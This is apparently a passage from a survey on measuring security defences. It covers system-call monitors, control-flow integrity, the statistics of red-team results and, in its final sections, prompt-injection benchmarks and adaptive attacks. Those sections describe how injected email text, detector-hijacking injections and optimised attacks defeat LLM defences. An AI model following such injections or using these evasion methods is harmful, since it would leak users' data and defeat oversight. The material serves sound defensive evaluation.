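To automate the search, the researchers described the security-relevant state of the operating system with variables, such as the current user and which files have changed. They wrote rules for how each system call changes these variables. They defined each attack by its result, so nobody has to list all the ways to disguise it. A model checker, a program that systematically explores every reachable state, then either finds an accepted sequence of system calls that produces the bad result or reports that none exists.

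They tried this on stored-run models of four real programs with known flaws. The search rediscovered disguised attacks that other researchers had constructed by hand. It took about two seconds or less to find an attack, and at most 75 seconds to rule one out. It also found attacks on the file server that Wagner and Soto had reported to be impossible. The two teams had trained their models on different data, so what an attacker can do can differ even with the same kind of monitor on the same kind of server.

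The search assumes an attacker who can make the program issue any calls from the moment it starts. A real attacker may gain control only at a point from which the accepted sequence can't be reached. The results also depend on a handwritten description of the operating system, and a gap in that description could cause the search to miss an attack.

The search can show engineers what to fix. In the toy program, the "run" command always switches to the same unprivileged user. If the monitor also checked the argument that specifies the user, an attacker could still run a shell but would not get administrator privileges. A score that counts permitted system calls regardless of their arguments would not change.

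When arguments vary, a monitor can learn what they normally look like. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, combine several such checks. One uses the average length μ and variance σ² of the text in normal arguments. For longer text of length *l*, it calculates an upper limit on how likely such an extreme length is:

$$p(l)=\frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 100, a 300-character name gets a value of about 0.0013 and looks very suspicious. But the check treats any name of average length or shorter as normal, so it would miss an attacker opening the password file, which has a short name. The other checks may catch this attack. Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect an attack whose arguments look just like normal ones.

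### Making the attack longer

Even if an attack remains possible, a better monitor may make it harder. Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, compared many models on four server programs, using between four and nine million system calls to train them. The models varied in three ways:

1. They looked at the system call alone, or also at the place in the program that made it, or at the full list of return addresses. This list shows which functions were waiting for others to finish.
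2. They treated calls one at a time or in groups that normally occur together.
3. They remembered different numbers of earlier calls or groups.

The goal was again to add an administrator account. For each model, the researchers searched exhaustively for the shortest accepted sequence containing the necessary calls. On one version of the Apache web server, a model that used return addresses and had a memory of one call accepted an attack of 28 calls. When the memory was two calls, the attack was impossible. The ordinary version of Apache was much easier to attack, since the goal took only three calls and the shortest attacks needed at most about six.

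Gao and colleagues point out that an attack's length may not matter, since attackers can often make as many calls as they like. They therefore also measured how much data an attacker would need to forge the return addresses. They showed that such forgery is possible, which earlier researchers had largely dismissed, but for one file server it took several kilobytes in some configurations. That could rule out an attack if the flaw leaves room for only a few hundred bytes.

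The third measure, fanout, is the number of transitions out of each state of the model. It doesn't depend on a particular run of the program, so it avoids one weakness of the average branching factor. But it counts harmless calls as well as dangerous ones, so it is an even worse measure of what the attacker can achieve.

The researchers recommend a model that uses return addresses, groups calls and stores two groups. Collecting the return addresses made a large test job take about 6% longer. The comparison leaves out false alarms because the researchers assume that the training data include everything the program normally does. A model that stores more is also more likely to flag harmless behaviour that wasn't in its training data. Because the comparison doesn't fix the false-alarm rate, it favours strict models.

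### The false alarms needed to catch the best imitation

*Gray-Box Anomaly Detection using System Call Monitoring* (Gao, 2007) brings false alarms back into the evaluation. Its system sends each request to two different servers that do the same job, for example one on Linux and one on Windows, and compares their system calls. The calls differ, but the system learns which sequences on one server usually accompany which sequences on the other.

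An attack that takes over one server is unlikely to work on the other if the two don't share the same flaw. The hijacked server then has to look normal and also behave in a way that fits what the healthy server is doing with the same request.

Gao estimated the mimicry attack hardest to tell from normal behaviour and set the threshold low enough to catch it. He then replayed recorded traffic and counted false alarms. For the web server, he counted as few as three in more than two million requests, or about one in 700,000. That is far better than the one in 50,000 that the company with 20 daily intrusions needed for half of its alarms to be real. For a game server, he counted 14 in 39,000 events, or about one in 2,800, which is too high for that company. An alternative comparison designed for the game server brought its false alarms close to zero.

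Collins and Reiter asked the same kind of question when they calculated the false alarms needed to hold an intruder to one machine. This question suits a defender who can't tolerate any successful attack. But the answer depends on how well the best attack is estimated, since a cleverer one might stay below the threshold. The protection also slowed the servers. The web server could handle only about half as much traffic as a standalone server on the same machine, and players on the game server waited an extra 8 to 86 milliseconds.

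### Restricting where a program can jump

Control-flow integrity (CFI) applies a similar restriction inside the program. A running program often jumps to an address it has stored in memory, such as the place to resume when a function finishes. An attacker who can overwrite that address can redirect the program. CFI checks each of these jumps against a list of permitted destinations and stops the program if the destination isn't on the list.

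An early score for CFI, average indirect target reduction (AIR), measures how many destinations it removes. If a program has *n* such jumps, *S* possible destinations without CFI, and *T<sub>i</sub>* permitted destinations for jump *i*, the score is:

$$\text{AIR}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{T_i}{S}$$

An average can hide one badly protected jump. Suppose a program has 1,000 jumps and a million possible destinations. If CFI limits 999 of the jumps to one destination each but leaves the last unrestricted, the score is still 99.9%. A percentage also hides the size of the program. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) points out that a score of 99% leaves about 100,000 possible destinations in a program with 10 megabytes of code.

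They tested the score on a tiny program with a deliberate flaw, protected by a loose but common kind of CFI. They also counted gadgets, which are short pieces of existing code that an attacker can chain together:

| | Without CFI | With CFI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted destinations | 1,850,580 | 19,611 | 99.06% (AIR) |
| Reachable gadgets | 128,929 | 1,462 | 98.86% |

Five of the remaining 1,462 gadgets were enough to run any code the attacker wanted. A defence that removed every gadget except those five would score 99.996% and still let the attacker do this.

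Carlini and colleagues next considered the strictest possible list, which permits a jump only if some normal run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build such a defence, so they checked by hand that each jump in their attacks also occurs in normal use. They assumed the attacker could write anything to the program's memory at one point during its run. Powerful attacks remained possible in five of six real programs they studied.

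The strict list fails because some of the code it permits is powerful. A standard function for formatting text can also write to memory, and an attacker who controls its inputs can use it to perform any computation. This worked on every program but one, whose developers had written their own limited version of the function. Limiting what the permitted functions can do may therefore be more useful than removing a few more destinations from the list.

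Return jumps are another weakness. If ten parts of a program use the same function, the list must allow it to return to any of the ten. A shadow stack prevents this by keeping a protected record of which part called the function. Adding one stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. An attacker may be able to run any code with all of the program's permissions, run code but make only some system calls, or only read the program's memory. This scale is much more informative about the remaining danger than AIR, although it doesn't account for what the memory contains or how valuable it is. CFI can also stop an attack completely. The researchers found that it blocked an attack on a known flaw in Apache because the attacker could no longer get control of the memory.

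### When counting is good enough

Counting is still useful as a quick first comparison. It needs no list of attacker goals and no handwritten description of the operating system, so an engineer can repeat it after every change to a design. Giffin and colleagues criticise the average branching factor but acknowledge that it is a convenient way to compare models.

The average branching factor ranks two defences correctly when one permits everything the other does. The stricter defence then can't allow an attack that the looser one blocks. Gao and colleagues say that this relationship provably holds between two models when one uses more information about each call, or a longer history of calls, and nothing else changes. It also holds between the models of the toy program, which is why the average branching factor never ranked a weaker model above a stronger one.

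But ranking the defences doesn't show whether the better one is good enough. In his thesis, Gao proves that one of his models accepts only sequences that fit the program's structure. The flow chart with memory also has this property, but it still accepted the attack that ran a shell with administrator privileges.

If each defence permits something that the other blocks, even their ranking is unreliable. One may leave 1,000 gadgets that are useless to an attacker, while the other leaves only five that are enough for an attack. Carlini and colleagues propose a simple check for such cases, the Basic Exploitation Test. The evaluator applies the defence to a small program with a realistic flaw, chooses one of the three outcomes and tries to achieve it. A defence that fails the test is inadequate, however many destinations it has removed. One that passes may still fail on a larger program, because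 the attacker has more code to work with.

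## How can one tell whether such a score is right?

Wagner and Soto ruled out some attacks on a file server that Giffin and colleagues later found. Both teams could be right about the monitors they tested, because they had trained them on different data. To validate a score, an evaluator has to check both that it is correct for the system tested and that it applies outside the test.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) divides this question into four. Construct validity is whether a measure matches what it is supposed to measure. For example, an F1 score on a benchmark shows how well a detector separates the benchmark's labelled classes, not how well it detects intrusions in a company. Internal validity is whether other explanations for the result can be ruled out. Attacks may fail because the testing software is broken, for instance, and this can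 happen in prompt-injection tests too. External validity is how far the result applies to other systems, and conclusion validity is whether the statistics support the claim. The review puts construct validity first because a failure there can invalidate the whole study, and conclusion validity last because it is the only one researchers can repair after collecting the data.

### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

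A search for attacks gives a lower bound on what an attacker can still do, and a proof gives an upper bound that holds only for systems and attackers that fit its model. The evaluator should report the gap between the two bounds as the uncertainty.

In the simple plant from earlier, 90% of any deviation remains after each step, and the attacker can add 1 unit per step without an alarm. A tester who tries ten-step attacks reaches a deviation of 6.5 units, while the formula proves that no attack can pass 10. The true limit is therefore between 6.5 and 10, and longer attacks would narrow the gap. But if 95% of the deviation really remains after each step, a 15-step attack on the real plant would reach 10.7, which is above the proven limit, and the tester would know that the model was wrong. Attacks on the real system are therefore worth running even when a proof is available.

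Some researchers who study attacks on machine-learning classifiers publish both bounds. They usually measure accuracy, which the defender wants to be high, so the upper and lower bounds are reversed compared with a score for what the attacker can do. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) explains that the accuracy a proof guarantees is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and the accuracy that remains under actual attacks is an upper bound. The gap can be large. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma and Durand, 2024) reports that few people can use defences with proofs, because they have performed so much worse than the best defences without proofs.

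*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that the share of attacks an intrusion detector withstood was up to 30 percentage points higher than its guaranteed accuracy. However, the first figure covers only traffic that the detector classified correctly before the attack, while the second covers all traffic. Suppose a detector classifies 80% of traffic correctly and withstands attacks on 90% of that. Under attack, it then classifies 72% of all traffic correctly. If the guarantee covers 60%, the gap across all traffic is 12 points, but the published figures would differ by 30. The attacks in the study were also designed against a different classifier, so an attacker who targeted this detector directly might do better.

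Even a narrow gap doesn't help if the proof leaves out what real attackers do. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, by Koblitz and Menezes, discusses this problem in cryptography. Its examples include security definitions that omit side channels, such as timing or power use, which can leak a secret. An attacker who measures these can break a system without contradicting the proof. *Position* (2025) makes a similar criticism of certified classifiers, whose certificates guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter the result. The classifier can certify an input that an attacker has already changed, so the certificate can't show whether the input is safe.

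### When 100 attacks raise no alarm

Collins and Reiter estimated each chance of detection from 100 simulated attacks. Suppose none of the 100 raises an alarm. If the true chance of detection is *P*, this happens with probability (1 − *P*)<sup>100</sup>, which is 5% when *P* is about 3%. *P* is therefore at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

That small range makes an enormous difference to the attacker's gain. In the takeover model, an intruder who makes *k* attempts expects to keep *k*(1 − *P*)<sup>*k*</sup> units, where a unit is the number of machines taken in one attempt. At *P* = 3%, the intruder does best with about 33 attempts and expects to keep 12 units. At *P* = 0, the gain has no limit. The estimate is much more stable for a stronger detector:

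| Alarms in 100 simulated attacks | Plausible chance of detection (95% confidence) | Intruder's best expected gain, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% to 60% | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11% | 3 to 22 |
| 0 | 0% to 3% | 12 to unlimited |

The score is least certain where the defence is weakest, and more simulations may not solve this. If 1,000 attacks in a row raised no alarm, the lower limit would rise to about 123 units, but there would still be no upper limit. The evaluator can set an upper limit by restricting how long the attack lasts. An intruder who has only an hour can make 120 attempts of 30 seconds each, so the range after 100 simulations without an alarm would be 12 to 120 units.

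These figures assume that the simulations are independent. Collins and Reiter ran theirs on 50 intervals of recorded traffic, so many of the simulated attacks shared the same background traffic. If that traffic alone determined whether the alarm went off, 100 simulations without an alarm would count as at most 50 independent ones. The chance of detection could then be almost 6%, and the lower limit on the intruder's gain would fall from 12 units to about 6.

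Taking the highest of many estimates adds another error. Collins and Reiter tested 140 combinations of aggressiveness and success rate. If the true chance of detection were 5% for every combination, the intruder could expect at most about 7 units from any of them. But with 100 independent simulations per combination, there would be a 56% chance that at least one raised no alarm and so appeared to offer an unlimited gain. An evaluator should therefore repeat the most successful attack with new simulations before publishing its result.

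Pendleton and colleagues recommend treating security metrics as random variables and describing their whole distribution, since an average alone hides this kind of uncertainty. But repeating live attacks can be difficult, because an attack may crash its target and restoring the machine to the same state can take a long time (Milenkoski, Vieira and colleagues, *Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2015).

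The same calculation applies when every attack fails. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) considers this case for attacks that extract secrets from traces left in a processor. If 35 attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could still be about 8%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar statistics to tests of whether AI models produce harmful output. If none of 520 independent prompts produces harmful output, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. But if each success copied a database of a million records, an attacker could still expect nearly 6,000 records per attempt.

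### Bringing in other attackers

The skill of the testers can matter more than the number of attacks they run. Kaur imagines testers who would succeed 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. One failure by these testers reduces the odds that the system is weak to a ninth of what they were. If the testers would instead succeed 85% of the time against a strong system, one failure reduces the odds by only a third.

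Running the same attacks with the defence switched off is a useful check. If they still fail, their failure against the defended system is no evidence that the defence works.

Pendleton and colleagues describe penetration resistance, the effort a red team needs to break into a system, and warn that the result depends on the team. A second team that hasn't seen the first team's attacks can show how thorough the first team's search was. If the second team quickly finds an attack with a much higher payoff, the first score mostly reflected what the first team happened to try.

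Attacks can also behave differently in a simulation than on real equipment. Urbina and colleagues used a physical water treatment plant and a simulated power grid. The results from both support their general finding about cumulative tests, but can't show whether the grid simulation gives the right amount of damage. To find out, an evaluator would need to run the same attacks on a simulation and on the equipment it represents. The comparison should focus on the most damaging attacks, because a simulation could be right about most attacks and still be wrong about the one that determines the score.

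### Does the ranking survive different payoffs?

An evaluator who is unsure about a payoff can check whether it affects the choice between defences. Suppose an attacker facing defence C can take either 200 customer records or 5 design files, while an attacker facing defence D can take either 50 records or 20 design files. If a design file is worth *w* records, the scores are:

$$R_C=\max(200,\,5w),\qquad R_D=\max(50,\,20w)$$

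D is better if a design file is worth less than 10 records, and C is better if it is worth more. The company doesn't need to know the exact value. If its managers agree that a design file is worth between 50 and 500 records, they should choose C.

The evaluator can test a ranking of defences by removing the most successful attack and recalculating the scores. If the ranking changes, it depends on that single attack. A ranking is most reliable when one defence leaves the attacker with less from every attack than the other does, because no choice of payoffs can then reverse it.

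Iannacone and Bridges tested how much each input affected the result of their cost model, and found in their survey that such tests were rare. The test can reveal that a ranking depends heavily on one guess, as it did with the price of data in their simulation.

### Predicting losses in real incidents

The hardest check is whether systems with worse scores later suffer greater losses. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, looked for such evidence in work from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security. He concluded that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear", because researchers had rarely compared them with data from real operations. Many methods also borrowed assumptions from other fields without good evidence that they held for security.

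Reliability models often assume that failures arrive at a constant rate. If attacks did too, a computer that had gone a year without an alarm would be as likely to have one tomorrow as a new computer. Pendleton and colleagues describe a study by Holm that examined 5.6 million malware alarms on more than 260,000 computers. The time before a computer's first alarm followed a Pareto distribution, which means that the longer a computer had gone without an alarm, the less likely it was to have one on any given day. An operator who assumed a constant rate would get the risk wrong for both new and old computers. But the study counted alarms, so it can't show how long undetected infections take.

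Later reviews are hardly more encouraging. *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (2021) cites earlier surveys that found almost no security indicators backed by solid theory or empirical evidence. Many lacked even a clear scale or unit. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) still cites Verendel's conclusion and doesn't validate such models.

Pendleton and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Liu and others, which suggested that data breaches could be predicted from outward signs such as poorly managed networks and blacklisted addresses. These signs measure how carefully an organisation runs its network, and the study used them to predict whether a breach would occur, so it is not evidence that a calculated attacker payoff predicts the size of a loss.

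Comparing losses is also difficult because organisations face different attackers. Suppose two companies have 1,000 computers each. In the first, 200 computers encounter malware and 20 become infected. In the second, 50 encounter it and 10 become infected. The second company has half as many infections, but its defences fail in 20% of encounters, compared with 10% at the first. Pendleton and colleagues suggest using the level of threat as a base rate to make comparisons fairer, but one company may still have attracted more skilful attackers.

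A worst-case score is even harder to check, because a year without a disaster doesn't contradict it. The attacker may have been unlucky or may not have tried. A loss larger than the supposed upper bound would show that the score was wrong. To learn more than that, an evaluator would have to follow many organisations for years.

Shostack + Friends' *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* replies that Verendel's hypothesis is too broad. It argues that nobody would claim to represent health correctly with numbers, yet many aspects of health are useful to measure. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) accepts Verendel's criticism but argues that people need imperfect metrics to make security decisions. Both points are reasonable, and a company has to choose a detector even if nobody has validated the scores. But medical tests are useful because research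 has linked them to health. Pendleton and colleagues give the example of blood glucose and say security needs similar research into which metrics reflect which properties.

### Are payoffs more subjective than accuracy?

One objection to payoff scores is that somebody has to invent the payoffs, while a detection rate is an objective count. Iannacone and Bridges partly accept this, and consider the difficulty of finding accurate inputs a main drawback of their own cost model and all earlier ones like it.

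A detection rate also weights attacks, by how often each kind appears in the test. Suppose a test contains 90 network scans and 10 data thefts. A detector that catches every scan but no thefts scores 90%, while one that catches two-thirds of the scans and every theft scores 70%. If the test instead contains 50 of each, the same detectors score 50% and 83%. The ranking reverses because the test's builders chose a different mix of attacks.

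Test organisers sometimes give some errors more weight than others. The KDD Cup, a 1999 contest based on the DARPA data, did this for different kinds of classification error. According to Iannacone and Bridges, the organisers apparently chose the weights to compensate for the uneven number of examples in each category, and didn't discuss what the errors would cost in practice.

The reply is right that accuracy involves judgement, but that doesn't make any particular set of payoffs correct. Counting stolen records or captured machines requires little invention once the attacker's goal is clear. Measuring a stolen record and a broken pump on the same scale requires much more, so the objection is much stronger there.

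Adaptive attackers will change the mix of attacks they use. This weakens another argument that supporters of accuracy could make, that the mix in a test might match the mix in real life, which researchers can at least measure. Researchers can calculate a worst-case score without knowing how common each attack is, although the score depends more heavily on the payoff of a single attack. The best way to settle the argument in a particular case is to publish the detection rate and the attacker's gain for every kind of attack, so that readers who disagree with the weights can use their own.

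### Tuning a defence to the score

If buyers rely on a score, developers have a reason to improve it even when this does little for security. Suppose an evaluator counts only stolen records. A developer could make the database refuse to release more than 20 records to anyone without extra approval. The score would fall to 20, even though an attacker might still be able to delete the whole database.

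Scores based on counting are especially easy to improve in this way, as shown by the control-flow defence that removed 99% of an attacker's options. Pendleton and colleagues give another example, the attack surface, which measures the number and severity of the ways to attack a system through its interfaces. Uninstalling a security program can reduce the attack surface without making the system safer.

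A defence can also become too specialised in the attacks it has seen. Two categories of attack in the KDD Cup data, outsiders gaining access to a machine and ordinary users gaining administrator privileges, differed greatly between the training and test sets. Contestants found both very hard to classify. Iannacone and Bridges recount that Sabhnani and Serpen later combined the two sets and divided them again, so that the detectors trained on attacks similar to those in the test. The same methods then did vastly better. A developer who knows the evaluator's attacks in advance has the same advantage.

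An evaluator can detect tuning by keeping some attacks and goals secret until the developer has finished the defence. If the published attacks gain at most 20 records but a secret one gains 4,000, the residual attacker capability is at least 4,000 records. The developer can then fix that weakness, so the evaluator will need new secret attacks for the next test. Scores from different years will be comparable only if the evaluator also runs the new attacks against the old defences.

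## What do today's prompt-injection scores measure?

Developers of prompt-injection defences often test them against a fixed set of published attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences for AI models. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

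Weak attacks are not the only problem with tests of these defences, which also count three different events. The model may read injected text, it may follow that text, and the attacker may get what they wanted. Scores often combine these events, although only the last one benefits the attacker.

### Three events that scores merge

Suppose an AI assistant reads an email with hidden text telling it to send the user's latest invoice to an outside address. The injection is present as soon as the assistant opens the email. The assistant follows the injection if it tries to send the invoice, and the attacker succeeds if the right file arrives. The assistant might instead ignore the text, or follow it but attach the wrong file.

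| Event | Usual score | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text is present | A filter's detection rate and false-alarm rate | Whether the model would have followed the text |
| The model follows it | Share of responses that carry out the injected instruction | Whether this gained the attacker anything |
| The attacker reaches the goal | Attack success rate of an agent | What the goal was worth and how hard the attacker had to try |

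Evaluators also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the defended system still completes. Without this measure, an agent that refused every request would look perfectly secure.

"Attack success" doesn't always mean that the attacker gained something. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) counts an attack as successful if it gets past a filter, whatever the model then does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) counts one as successful if the model's response follows the injected instruction. One of its example injections tells the model to switch off logging and confirm with a set phrase. A model without access to the logging system could print the phrase, but the attacker would gain nothing.

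Separating the events can reverse the ranking of two defences. Gupta and Tembey compared methods that look for injections in a model's internal activity, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs for each of two models. They scored each method by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that the method gives a random attack a higher score than a random benign input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for two of the methods:

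| Model and method | All attacks | Attacks the model followed | Attacks it didn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PIShield | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, Attention Tracker | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, PIShield | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, Attention Tracker | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield is trained to recognise inputs that contain an injection. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, which is closer to measuring whether the injection is taking control. On Gemma, PIShield looks far better overall, but Attention Tracker is better at picking out the attacks the model followed. The researchers adapted both methods to their own test format, so the results compare these versions rather than the original products.

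A filter that blocks every injection also blocks many that would have done no harm. Suppose 1,000 emails contain injections, and the model would follow the injections in 100 of them. A filter that blocks all 1,000 has a detection rate of 100%, but it also stops 900 emails the model would have handled safely. Another filter blocks 80 of the dangerous emails and 45 of the others. Its detection rate is only 12.5%, but it cuts the share of injections that the model follows from 10% to 2%.

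The *BASIS* evaluation scores this drawback as the share of harmless injected inputs that the defence blocks. In the example, the first filter blocks 100% of them and the second blocks 5%. An ordinary false-alarm rate would not show this difference, because it covers only inputs with no injection. But the remaining 2% is an average, and an attacker who knew the second filter could do better.

### What filter scores show

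Filter scores can be misleading even as measures of how well a filter detects injections. Shire and Kim tested seven filters on ordinary test data and on several harder sets. One filter had an F1 score above 0.98 on the ordinary data but raised a false alarm on about a third of a set of harmless, security-related texts from public sources. The researchers chose these texts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate the false-alarm rate in normal use, but it suggests that someone who often writes about computer security could get many false alarms.

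For the three filters that Shire and Kim trained, no threshold gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on the public texts. The lowest average false-alarm rates they could reach were between 23% and 28%. Training on specially written harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but left many on the public texts. Detection could also depend on the subject of the text. One filter detected only 43.5% of attacks in text about code, but nearly all attacks in text about other subjects.

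If every attack in the training data comes from one collection and every benign text from another, a filter can also do well by learning to tell the collections apart. A leave-one-dataset-out test checks for this by training the filter on all but one of the collections and testing it on the one left out. Gupta and Tembey describe work by Fomin (2026) in which detectors based on a model's internal activity did substantially worse on this kind of test.

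A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful filter either, as Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found with two detectors:

| Detector | Injected tasks | AUC | False-alarm rate | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Language tasks, such as spotting spam | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Multiple-choice questions | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

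AUC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but operators also need a threshold. An AUC of 1.00 means some threshold would have separated nearly all the injections from the clean inputs, but the threshold Attention Tracker used let more than two-thirds of the injections through.

Attention Tracker's good result in Gupta and Tembey's study also depended on the attackers never seeing the detector's scores, although they did adapt to the model. When Jia and colleagues optimised injections against both the model and the detector, Attention Tracker missed between 66% and 100% of them, depending on the test and on how much of the injected text the attacker could change. The model followed every injection the detector missed. These adaptive tests were small, with 50 cases from one set and 25 from the other.

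Shire and Kim didn't test their filters against this kind of attacker. Their attacks come from a fixed collection and don't change in response to the filter, so the filters might have worse weaknesses than the tests revealed.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

The attack success rate of an agent is usually closer to what the attacker gains, because the evaluator looks at what the agent did. A common test is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built from simulated email, messaging, travel and banking systems. It pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal in that environment:

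| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** | |

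In each case, the agent encounters the injection in something it reads while working on the user's task, such as an email or a web page. A short program then checks whether the attacker's goal was met in the simulated environment, for example whether an email went to the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have another AI model judge the outcome, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

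Today's prompt-injection tests report three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An injection can also disrupt the user's task without achieving that goal. Most of the 2024 models tested lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of utility when attacked.

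An agent may have a low attack success rate because it couldn't complete the attacker's task, not because it resisted the injection. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the task even after following the injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, which shows whether the agent can carry it out at all.

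That paper counts more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker goals, compared with 629 in the original. Two AgentDojo results may therefore cover different cases, especially if they come from different years.

### Attacks on models trained to resist

Some developers train the model itself to ignore injections. StruQ and SecAlign are two such defences, and their papers reported excellent results against injections optimised to control the model. But the tests mainly used a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase.

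Jia and colleagues tried a wider range of injected tasks, including spotting spam and correcting grammar. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the injected task. They first used a standard optimisation method, then adapted it to imitate the special markers that both defences use to separate instructions from data. These are the results on 50 cases:

| Defence | Originally reported | Standard attack, varied tasks | Adapted attack, varied tasks |
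|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| No defence | Not given | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of StruQ's apparent protection disappeared before the researchers adapted the attack, probably because the models had learned to resist only a narrow kind of instruction. SecAlign did better, but its protection was only partial, with scores of 0.72 and 0.88 on a second set of 25 cases. It also sharply lowered the model's score on legitimate language tasks, from 0.65 to 0.48.

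An adapted attack isn't always stronger. For a simpler attack written by hand, the adapted version scored 0.04 against SecAlign and the original scored 0.06. Jia and colleagues suggest that the adapted text may have been too long for the model to process well. An evaluator should therefore try both versions and keep the more successful one.

### A detector that an attacker can control

In a known-answer check, the defender gives a second model a secret key and an instruction to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows, then adds the untrusted text. If the key is missing from the response, the defender assumes the model followed an injection and blocks the text.

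Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that the key is in the same prompt as the injected text, so an injection can make the detection model repeat it even if the attacker doesn't know the key. They wrote injections that did this during the check but gave the protected model the attacker's task afterwards.

Let ε<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the detection model follows its own instruction despite the injection, and ε<sub>2</sub> the chance that it follows the injection. An ordinary injection goes undetected only in the first case. With the adapted kind, the response contains the key in both cases, so the chance of missing it is:

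$$\Pr(\text{miss})=\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

If the model always follows one instruction or the other, ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> add up to 1 and the detector misses every attack. Training doesn't help much. DataSentinel, a version of this check, uses a detection model trained to follow injections more readily, which lowers ε<sub>1</sub> but raises ε<sub>2</sub>. Compared with the untrained model, DataSentinel was only about 1% better on existing attacks and up to 88% worse on the new ones.

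Choudhary and colleagues measured the detector and the protected model separately as well as together. These are four of their seven injected tasks, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the protected model. The success scores measure how well it performed the injected task:

| Injected task | Detection rate | Success score without the detector | Success score with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
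| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Logical inference | 12.7% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
| Summarisation | 53.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

Reporting the stages separately shows where the protection comes from. The detector helped most with summarisation, the task its developers trained it on. It made little difference on the other tasks, and most of the remaining failures came from the protected model. All of these injected tasks are harmless, so the scores measure how often an attacker could control the model, not how much damage that would do.

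### Twelve defences and one determined attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested a wider range of defences, often with agents. In a repeated loop, an attacker proposed an injection, checked how well it worked, and changed the most promising versions. In their search attack, one language model suggested the changes and another scored the results. A second attack used reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model to repeat whatever earned a high score. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

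Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
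| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Uses a known-answer check | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other two defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against each.

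Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. AgentDojo's built-in attacks worked as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. PIGuard did best of the filters, but adaptive attacks still beat it 71% of the time, often enough that they would be very useful to a criminal.

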